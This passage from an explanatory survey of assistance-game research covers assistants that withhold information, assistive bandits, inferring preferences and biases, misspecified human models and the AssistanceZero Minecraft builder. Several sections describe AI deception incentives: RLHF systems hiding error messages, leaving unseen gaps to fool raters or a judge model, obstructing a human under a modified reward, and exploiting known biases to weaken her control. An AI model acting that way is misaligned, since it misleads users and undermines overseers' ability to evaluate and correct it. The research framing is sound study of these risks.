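with the summary. When the manual tells her that the better option is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she always thinks that 4 is at stake, and is wrong less than 2% of the time.

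Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. The summary does better only because, under the Boltzmann formula, people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. Whether an assistant should withhold such details therefore depends on whether people actually make mistakes in this way.

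The result also depends on β, and in this example the summary is better only if β is above about 0.77. At β = 0.5, the payoff is 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, because a more error-prone human benefits a lot from knowing when 7 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues proved that for any single decision, extra information never hurts if β is small enough. If β is large enough and the information is only about how much better the best option is, withholding it is better, although the gain from doing so shrinks towards zero as the human approaches perfect rationality.

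### Why information still has no negative value

These examples seem to conflict with the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. With several players, information can hurt, but mainly when their interests differ. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) identified games in which more information is good for everyone, including games with a shared reward. But as Emmons and colleagues point out, that line of work covers games in which everyone acts once, at the same time. In a POAG, the human can learn from what the assistant does.

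A rational human who has the list of CUDA versions gains from the interference because she can learn from the assistant's whole policy. The table shows what she sees for one version.

| The version is | Full list | Assistant always hides this version | Assistant hides it only if incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| available and compatible | listed | missing | listed |
| available but incompatible | listed | missing | missing |
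| unavailable | missing | missing | missing |

Always hiding the version is a garbling of the full list, because anyone with the list could cross the version out. Hiding it only if it is incompatible is not a garbling, because the full list doesn't show which versions are incompatible. The shorter list therefore also conveys the assistant's knowledge of compatibility.

Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another rule that had the same effect on the world and the reward but gave the human strictly more information, assuming she knows which rule it follows. Hiding incompatible versions is not interference in this sense. But if the assistant knows that a door is locked, not trying the handle while the human watches can be interference, because trying it would have shown her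 this.

With this definition, the conflict disappears. Emmons and colleagues proved that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. If the assistant's policy in an optimal pair does interfere, the assistant can switch to the more informative one. The human can then add noise to what she sees, as the cook could with the oven light, and act as before, so the reward stays the same.

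One difficulty is that there may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last. The proof avoids this by choosing, at each step, the optimal assistant policy that leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. A more informative optimal policy would reduce that uncertainty further, so none can exist.

The argument holds only if the human adjusts to the assistant's policy. The human who picks her favourite computer and the one who makes Boltzmann errors do not adjust in the required way, so in both examples the assistant also interferes under the second definition.

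### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second, but only for some products, and can hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, using only the attribute she sees. The best products to hide are those that score lowest on the second attribute, counting any score the assistant cannot see as 0.5.

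They ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100. The table gives the exact averages for the two extremes, a human who picks at random and one who always takes the best visible product by her own attribute.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 | Careful human, assistant sees 0 | Careful human, assistant sees 2 | Careful human, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
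| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the human picks at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products, leaving only its own choice, even though it knows less than she does. If she chooses carefully, hiding a product conveys some of what the assistant knows but keeps her from using some of what she knows. An assistant that knows nothing should hide nothing, one that sees two products should hide one, and one that sees all five should hide two or three. The simulations showed the same pattern.

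The gains from hiding products are small when the human is careful. An assistant that sees two products adds about 0.02 by hiding one, and an assistant that sees all five adds 0.08. If the fully informed assistant could tell her everything, they would average 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half of what telling her would.

### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour "interference" because it need not give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game, she can treat the assistant as part of her environment, which is the single-agent reduction with the roles reversed. The state hidden from her then includes what the assistant has observed, and the usual belief update gives her the correct probability of each state of the world. Her beliefs are therefore calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely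 happen 70% of the time.

If the assistant reverses the oven light a quarter of the time, a cook who knows this and starts at even odds will be 70% sure that the pie is done when the light comes on, and she will be right 70% of the time. The interference makes her less certain but does not mislead her. A cook who does not know about the reversals will be 90% sure but still right only 70% of the time.

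The human does not have to know the assistant's policy exactly. A calibrated probability distribution over the policies it might have is enough. If the assistant changes between games, she also needs to know its first policy and the rule by which it changes.

Few users of a real AI system could meet these conditions. People can't read a neural network's policy, and its developer may update it without explaining what changed. They can learn simple regularities, such as that an assistant leaves out incompatible software, but they would need long experience with similar systems to form calibrated probabilities for everything it might hide. Without that knowledge, the user in the cluster example wrongly believes that a GPU computer exists, which most people would call deception even if she benefits. Someone who takes the shortened CUDA list at face value makes the right choice, but may wrongly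 believe that the missing versions are unavailable. The claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive therefore needs some qualification.

The assistant's motive still differs from that of a system that hides its failures in order to win approval. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems to behave in ways that human evaluators prefer. When evaluators see only part of what a system does, this training can favour behaviour that looks better to them than it is. Emmons and colleagues cite an example in which a system trained this way has an incentive to hide error messages, whereas the assistant in their logging example reveals them.

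A user who notices a missing item cannot easily tell which of the two motives explains it. The results in Emmons and colleagues' paper all assume an assistant that responds optimally and shares the human's reward, so the interference always benefits her. An assistant with the wrong prior or the wrong model of the human might hide the option she wanted. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could notify users of omissions and let users override them.

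## A human still learning what she likes: the assistive bandit

In the models so far, the human already knows what she wants. But someone who has never tasted rhubarb can't know whether she likes it, and her first requests for it may show only that she is curious. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person, and what goes wrong if it assumes she knows her own preferences.

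A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. The player chooses repeatedly among N options, called arms, and each arm pays a random reward with an average that she doesn't know. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms and rewards she has seen so far.
2. The robot sees her request and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
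3. The human sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward, which the robot does not see.

Here θ describes how much reward each arm gives, and neither player knows it at the start. Regret is the reward they lose compared with pulling the best arm every time. Since the human follows a fixed learning strategy, the robot still faces a POMDP, but the hidden state must include both θ and what she has learned.

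### When the team finds the best arm

Helping is easy if the human already knows the arms and merely makes mistakes. Suppose she asks for the better of two arms 90% of the time. A robot that pulls whichever arm she has requested most often will, by Chan and colleagues' bound, make on average at most

1 / (√0.9 − √0.1)² = 2.5

wrong pulls, however long the game lasts. Someone who has to learn the arms by trying them can't do so well. Her regret keeps growing, at best with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

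The same robot can fail permanently with a human who is still learning. Suppose the cook asks for a pie every day. She knows she enjoys apple pie half the time, but she has never tried rhubarb, which she would enjoy 80% of the time. She is a greedy learner, so after trying rhubarb on the first day, she always asks for the pie with the best average so far. With probability 0.2, the first rhubarb pie disappoints her, so its average is 0 and she asks for apple. If the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it bakes apple from then on, and she never tastes rhubarb again. They then lose an average of 0.3 enjoyable pies a day, which makes the expected loss at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 a day.

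She would have got stuck without the robot too, but a robot that knew she was learning could have helped her. Chan and colleagues proved that the average regret per round can shrink to zero as long as she asks most often for the arm with the highest average so far. The robot makes her try every arm repeatedly, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most often. If it has her taste each pie every time the number of days doubles, the tastings take up only about 20 of the first 1,000 days. Her average for rhubarb eventually approaches 0.8, and her requests shift toward it.

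### Win-stay, lose-shift

Suppose the cook follows a cruder rule, "win-stay, lose-shift". If she enjoyed yesterday's pie, she asks for the same kind again, and if not, she asks for the other. Left alone, she switches away from rhubarb after 20% of rhubarb pies and away from apple after 50% of apple pies. She therefore eats rhubarb on 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, of days. She enjoys about 86 fewer pies every 1,000 days than if she always ate rhubarb, and she never improves, because she forgets everything before yesterday.

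With the right robot, she does as well as the best possible learner. The robot has a record of what it baked yesterday, so it can infer from her request whether she enjoyed that pie.

| Day | She asks for | What the robot can infer | It bakes | She enjoys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | nothing yet | apple | yes |
| 2 | apple | she enjoyed the apple pie | rhubarb | no |
| 3 | apple | she did not enjoy the rhubarb pie | rhubarb | yes |
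| 4 | rhubarb | she enjoyed the rhubarb pie | rhubarb | yes |

On day 3 she asks for apple only because the rhubarb disappointed her, so the robot can infer the rhubarb's reward from her request. A robot that can infer every reward this way can follow any strategy for an ordinary bandit, including the best one. Chan and colleagues proved this for any number of arms whose rewards are either 0 or 1.

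A robot that only counted her requests could badly misread them. If she enjoyed apple pie 60% of the time and the robot happened to settle on apple, she would ask for apple on 60% of days. The robot would take this as confirmation and might never go back to rhubarb.

What matters for the team is how much her requests reveal. Suppose each arm is equally likely to be the best, and the robot pulls a wrong arm in a given round with probability at most *f*. Her requests up to then must carry at least

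(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 5%, this is 2.8 of the 4 bits needed to name an arm. With two arms the bound is never positive, so it rules nothing out. Her requests must also carry at least as much information about the rewards she has seen, so the robot has to let her see enough of them in the first place.

A better learner can therefore be harder to help. Some good strategies involve random choices, and the robot can infer less about what she has experienced from a request made partly at random. Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a related effect in *Human irrationality* (2021). In their example, a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie near it, while an over-optimistic person risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so the robot can see which reward she prefers.

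### Training on one learner and testing on another

Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds, using five kinds of learner. The greedy learner chose at random 10% of the time. A Thompson sampler picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what she has seen. An upper-credible-limit learner favours arms that might turn out well, and psychologists have used this rule to model real people. The Gittins index is the optimal rule for a bandit with discounted rewards. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the robot for each learner, and another for a human who already knew how good each arm was but made occasional mistakes.

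With a robot trained for her, the human who followed win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner, who used the Gittins index. The table shows how much reward each robot added or lost over a game, compared with having no robot.

| Actual human | Trained on greedy | Trained on win-stay, lose-shift | Trained on Thompson | Trained on upper limit | Trained on Gittins | Trained on human who knows |
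|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows the arms | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The robot that expected a human who knew the arms harmed every learner except the upper-limit one. Expecting the human to be learning is not enough either, since the greedy learner gained only from the robot trained on her. That robot helped all four imperfect learners, so some assumptions carry over better than others. The loss of 0.71 with the Gittins learner reflects imperfect training, because a robot that just obeyed her would have scored 0.

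In a separate test, Chan and colleagues computed what a robot should believe about the arms after five requests from the human. When the robot wrongly assumed that she already knew the arms' values, it gave the true values less probability than it had at the start for three of the five learners.

In another version, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the human choose. The trained robot first tried the arms on her behalf, then watched what she chose, then pulled that arm for the remaining rounds. When the robot was trained with a human who already knew the arms' rewards, it skipped the first stage.

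In two blog posts seven years later, Chan still thought the paper's central idea was right, because people often find out what they like only by experiencing it. Chan thought the most valuable result was that a robot that ignores this can stop people from learning what they like. The win-stay, lose-shift result, which the paper calls surprising, now seemed fairly obvious to Chan. Chan's main criticism was that the setting might be too simple to be interesting. The project had begun with more general environments, and narrowing it to bandits made theorems easier to prove but removed much of what made the question worthwhile. The paper didn't test real people, and training a neural network on simulated ones avoided the question of how to build human learning into a practical algorithm. As far as Chan knew, nobody in AI safety had really built on the paper.

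### Preferences or biases

Chan and colleagues' robots had a definite learning strategy to assume, right or wrong. Nobody knows the strategy that a real person follows, so an obvious idea is to infer it from her behaviour along with her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Suppose the cook always takes apples when she could have cherries. Here are two explanations:

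- She prefers apples and always picks what she likes best.
- She prefers cherries and always picks what she likes least.

Both predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so no observation can change their relative odds. A robot that starts out giving the first 99 times the probability of the second will still do so after a million observations.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy p(R). Any reward function could be hers, because some planner turns it into that policy. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments can settle most ambiguity about her reward, but it can't settle which planner and reward function a person has. Whatever policy a robot then follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the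 worst possible regret.

Preferring the simpler theory, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce her policy. It then takes only a few more lines to add that she wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. A sensible account would need far more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a sensible account and its opposite are about equally simple.

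Their claim that every sensible account is complex is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. They conclude that a robot needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. In an assistance game, the human model supplies them.

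### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with as few such assumptions as possible. In their example, a student allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A robot should not conclude from this that the student enjoys losing sleep over a missed deadline.

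Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. Given a map and a reward function, it predicted how a person would move. They simulated 12 kinds of people on grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Both learning methods assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. One was also given the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, so it could learn the planner from those and use it to infer the remaining rewards. The other was given no rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and its estimates of the rewards together.

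Each score is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 kinds of people.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Network learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network starts as an optimal planner, then adjusts | 86.4% |
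| Network starts with no idea how people plan | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 71.9% |

The method scored almost nothing without a starting point, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. When it had one, learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong model. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because the network planned poorly. When the person was optimal, the network that had learned from known rewards scored 87%, while the exact algorithm scored 98%. But the exact algorithm works well only if people make few random mistakes. It scored only 9% with a Boltzmann-rational person, which is why its average is lower.

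Shah later told Filan that he doubted this method would matter for aligning very capable AI. He had come to accept much of the case for the Boltzmann model. That model's weakness is that it treats errors as random, so if someone makes the same mistake every time, it implies that she probably wanted the result.

### Biases in the hidden state

A modeller who can list the likely biases can put them in the hidden state next to θ. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, did this for an assistant that only gives advice. Write φ for the parameters of the human's biases and a′ for a suggested action. The human remains free to do something else, so the probability of the next state is

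P(s′ | s, a′, θ, φ) = Σ π(a | s, a′, θ, φ) T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over her possible actions *a*. This is the averaging step from the original reduction, except that her policy π now depends on the advice and on her biases. In De Peuter and Kaski's human model, she first thinks of an action herself by the Boltzmann formula, then compares it with the suggestion and is more likely to switch the better the suggestion looks to her. The assistant updates its belief about θ and φ together as it sees what she does. It can plan ahead, so it may make a suggestion partly because people with different biases would react to it differently.

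In one simulation, simulated people chose sights for a day trip from 100 options. About half of them refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant identified this bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. After about 11 interactions, it led to better trips than assistants that assumed everyone had the bias or nobody did.

In another, the human managed the stock of three products and might systematically expect too much or too little demand.

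| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 123.7 |
| Watch the human, infer her goal and biases, then take over | 165.6 |
| Advise, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| Advise, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving advice at all. Even an assistant that assumed no bias achieved 51.8 of the 61.8 points gained. This is partly because a person can ignore bad advice, whereas an assistant that has taken over carries out its own mistakes.

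This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because De Peuter and Kaski specified in advance which biases were possible, and always picking what one likes least was not among them. The simulated people also behaved according to the assistant's model of humans, with only its parameters unknown, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model itself is wrong. They warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken her control.

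### How much a wrong human model costs

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this for a robot that picks the θ that best explains the data.

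The discouraging theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how much sugar a cook pours. An arbitrarily small error in the human model can make the estimate of θ badly wrong. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under certain values of θ she is far more likely to pour the exact amounts in the data. These spikes in probability cover so few amounts that her policy remains nearly identical to the model's, but they change which θ fits best. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

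The encouraging theorem rules out such spikes. It requires the logarithm of the probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of θ, with a constant *c* that measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make her switch to vanilla. Then

E ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[ D(π* ‖ π̂) ],

where θ̂ is the robot's estimate, θ* is the truth, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how she really acts and how the robot thinks she acts. Halving that divergence halves the bound.

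Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the robot's model of the players was gradually brought closer to their actual behaviour, the robot's estimates of where they were trying to land steadily improved. In practice, a better human model may not always lead so directly to better estimates. A smaller bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and a more predictive human model did not help Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot.

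The kind of error matters as well as its size. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot that is wrong about a person's options takes her feedback as evidence for the opposite of what she wants.

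Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard human models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

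The discount factor shows how this can happen. Let Φ be any function of the state. If a person discounts by 0.9 per step, adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to her reward doesn't change how she acts, because the extra terms cancel along any path except for a constant. A robot that believes she discounts by 0.9 therefore can't tell whether her reward includes them. But if the correct factor is 0.99, the terms no longer cancel and leave −0.09Φ(s′), a bonus or penalty for visiting each state. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the mistake can be too.

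Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved that the effect of a wrong discount factor is limited. Their proof relies on the assumption that only one θ fits the data best, which excludes this ambiguity. Their limit can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and the same two discount factors, it allows a divergence of 720. The divergence is only about 0.25 for the distracted cook who picks the right filling 60% of the time when her assistant expects 88%. A designer who considers fewer reward functions is more likely to find that only one θ fits best, but is also more likely to leave out the true one.

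## Building houses in Minecraft: an assistance game solved at scale

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistance games solved in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own game, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, has about 10⁴⁰⁰. With so many goals, it's impossible to apply Bayes' rule to each one or calculate an exact best response, so neural networks have to approximate both.

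### The game

A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where players place and break cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameters θ are a blueprint, which only the human sees, that gives the right block for every position. The blueprints came from a collection of houses that people had built freely in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues set some aside for testing.

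At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and block type, there are over 20,000 actions, though only a small fraction are possible at any moment. The shared reward is

r = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where the edit distance *d* is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current building into the blueprint. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Without discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to how much closer the building has come to the blueprint, whichever player did the work.

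An assistant needs to know more about the blueprint for some tasks than for others. It can dig out a foundation with very little knowledge of the blueprint, but it needs a lot to add the final decorations.

### Why the standard method builds almost nothing

With a fixed human model, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). PPO plays many games with its current policy, then makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected. The table shows how the PPO assistants did over 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human that imitated real players. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

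| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO, with memory of the game so far | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO, reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| PPO, extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
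| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

At the start of training, the assistant has learned nothing about houses. If one block in 50 is right, placing a block earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and doing nothing earns 0. With PPO, the assistant therefore soon learns not to build. Building would earn a positive average reward if the assistant were right more than half the time, but it can only learn this by building. The human's actions also change the shared reward, which makes the effect of the assistant's own actions harder to detect.

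To reduce this noise, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn in a footnote that this "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". If 100 blocks are missing, finishing the house earns the assistant 100 under the shared reward, whoever places them. Under the modified reward, each block the human places leaves one fewer for the assistant to earn reward from, so it has a reason to stop her from building, perhaps by walling her in. It would also gain from her mistakes, since it would lose nothing when she placed a wrong block and earn 1 for removing it. An assistant that builds 3.5% of a house can hardly act on these incentives, but a more capable one could.

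### Predicting the goal, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating what might follow, which requires knowing the next state and the reward. In an assistance POMDP the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history *h* of the game and has four outputs:

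- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- a probability for each block type at each position in the blueprint
- a probability for each action the human might take next

The predicted blueprint serves as the belief about θ. It consists of 1,100 small distributions, one per position, instead of a single distribution over 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action because the edit distance is a sum over positions. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at an empty position, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

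The program then plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current history and picks the assistant action with the highest

Q(h, aᴿ) + c π(aᴿ | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ)).

Here Q is the action's average value in the simulations so far, and π is the network's probability for it. N(h) is the number of times earlier simulations chose an action at this point, and N(h, aᴿ) is the number of times they chose this one. The second term, weighted by *c*, favours actions to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from the network's prediction, works out the new state and adds the expected reward. When a simulation reaches a history that no earlier one has visited, the network estimates the remaining reward, and the program updates Q for every action along the way. After 100 simulations, the program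 favours the actions it tried most often.

The network revises its predicted blueprint after each simulated human action, so the search can take into account what the human is about to reveal. Fern and colleagues' simple average over goals could not do this. The human knows the blueprint, so if she places glass somewhere, glass probably belongs there. The program therefore also uses the revised prediction to judge the value of her action.

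The training program has each blueprint, which the assistant does not see, so it can directly correct the assistant's predictions of both the blueprint and the human's actions. It also trains the action probabilities to match the search's choices and the value estimate to match the rewards that followed. PPO has to learn from the rewards alone both to predict the goal and to act on its predictions. But a good prediction is not enough without planning. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained their best PPO assistant to predict the blueprint, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%.

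When AssistanceZero was tested without memory, the assistant contributed nothing, as one would expect, because its belief has to come from the history. The network also tended to predict houses like those it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier predictions. Removing the penalty cut the assistant's share from 25% to 18%. Search was needed only for training. The trained network did just as well by following its own action probabilities, as the last row of the table shows.

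### Eight models of a human builder

For the human model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. They then compared eight models of three kinds:

- PPO and AlphaZero players, which learned to maximise the reward without any data from people
- three imitation models, which learned to predict people's actions from the solo games, the assisted games or both
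- three mixed models, which used a method called piKL to search for rewarding actions while staying close to one of the imitation models

The prediction error in the next table is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14%.

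| Human model | Error, solo games | Error, assisted games | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Mixed, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
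| Mixed, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Mixed, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising players built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation models predicted single actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated and led to situations that the recorded games did not cover. Planning kept the mixed models moving towards the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues could adjust how closely these models followed the imitation model until they built at about the same speed as people.

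Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with mixed models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising players did worst. This is evidence against modelling people as Boltzmann-rational, as most earlier work did. The PPO player approximates that model, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe only one setting for how randomly it acted. The most accurate predictor was not the best training partner, which fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a model can predict people's actions better without being better for inferring their goals. Three of the eight test partners were mixed models, which somewhat favoured the assistants trained with mixed models.

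### Against imitation, and with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others trained much as language models are. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, much as a code-completion tool learns from finished programs. It acted only when it was confident of the builder's next action. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the pretrained network and learned to imitate the expert who had helped in the recorded games. All three assistants played with the mixed model trained on all games.

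| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The AssistanceZero assistant saved the human about 27% of her actions. The difference in how much of the house was completed is within the margin of error. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine games of expert help to imitate and might have done better with more. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million simulated steps, or about 5,500 full-length games. An advantage of assistance games is that they can turn a few recordings of people into unlimited practice.

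In the final test, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human assistant. Players get faster when they repeat a house, so Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the four conditions across participants. They also did not tell participants which assistant they were working with. Participants rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

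| Assistant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. This behaviour came from inferring the blueprint, not from explicit programming, since one broken block is evidence about the height of the whole wall.

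These results show that an assistance game can produce an assistant that is useful to real people even when the game is too hard to solve exactly. But the conditions were favourable. The players could see a complete blueprint, so they always knew what they wanted, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The study did not test the assistant with people who wanted to build something other than a house.

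### Deception and the missing comparison

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but did not train a full RLHF assistant for comparison. Raters of language models usually compare two versions of a single reply. In Minecraft, the equivalent would be comparing single actions, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Laidlaw and colleagues considered fine-tuning an adequate substitute because it often comes close to RLHF in language models. However, raters could have compared longer stretches of play, so the experiment shows an advantage over imitation but not over RLHF.

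Their argument about deception is theoretical too. In RLHF, an assistant is rewarded for approval, so it can gain reward by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ. Suppose the assistant leaves a gap in a wall where the player is unlikely to look. A rater who missed the gap might give the house full marks, but the missing block would still add to the edit distance.

This works in Minecraft because a program can compare the building with the blueprint. For a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model could read a description of the user's task and judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant could then no longer get a high reward by fooling only the user, but it could by fooling the judge, so they claim only that there would be "less incentive for deception". For programming tasks, they propose rewarding the assistant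 for passing tests that the user cannot see, which would give it a reason to look for bugs she hasn't noticed, if the tests cover them. Emmons and colleagues showed that even with a perfect reward function, an optimal assistant can have reasons to hide things from the human.

### Language models and hidden goals

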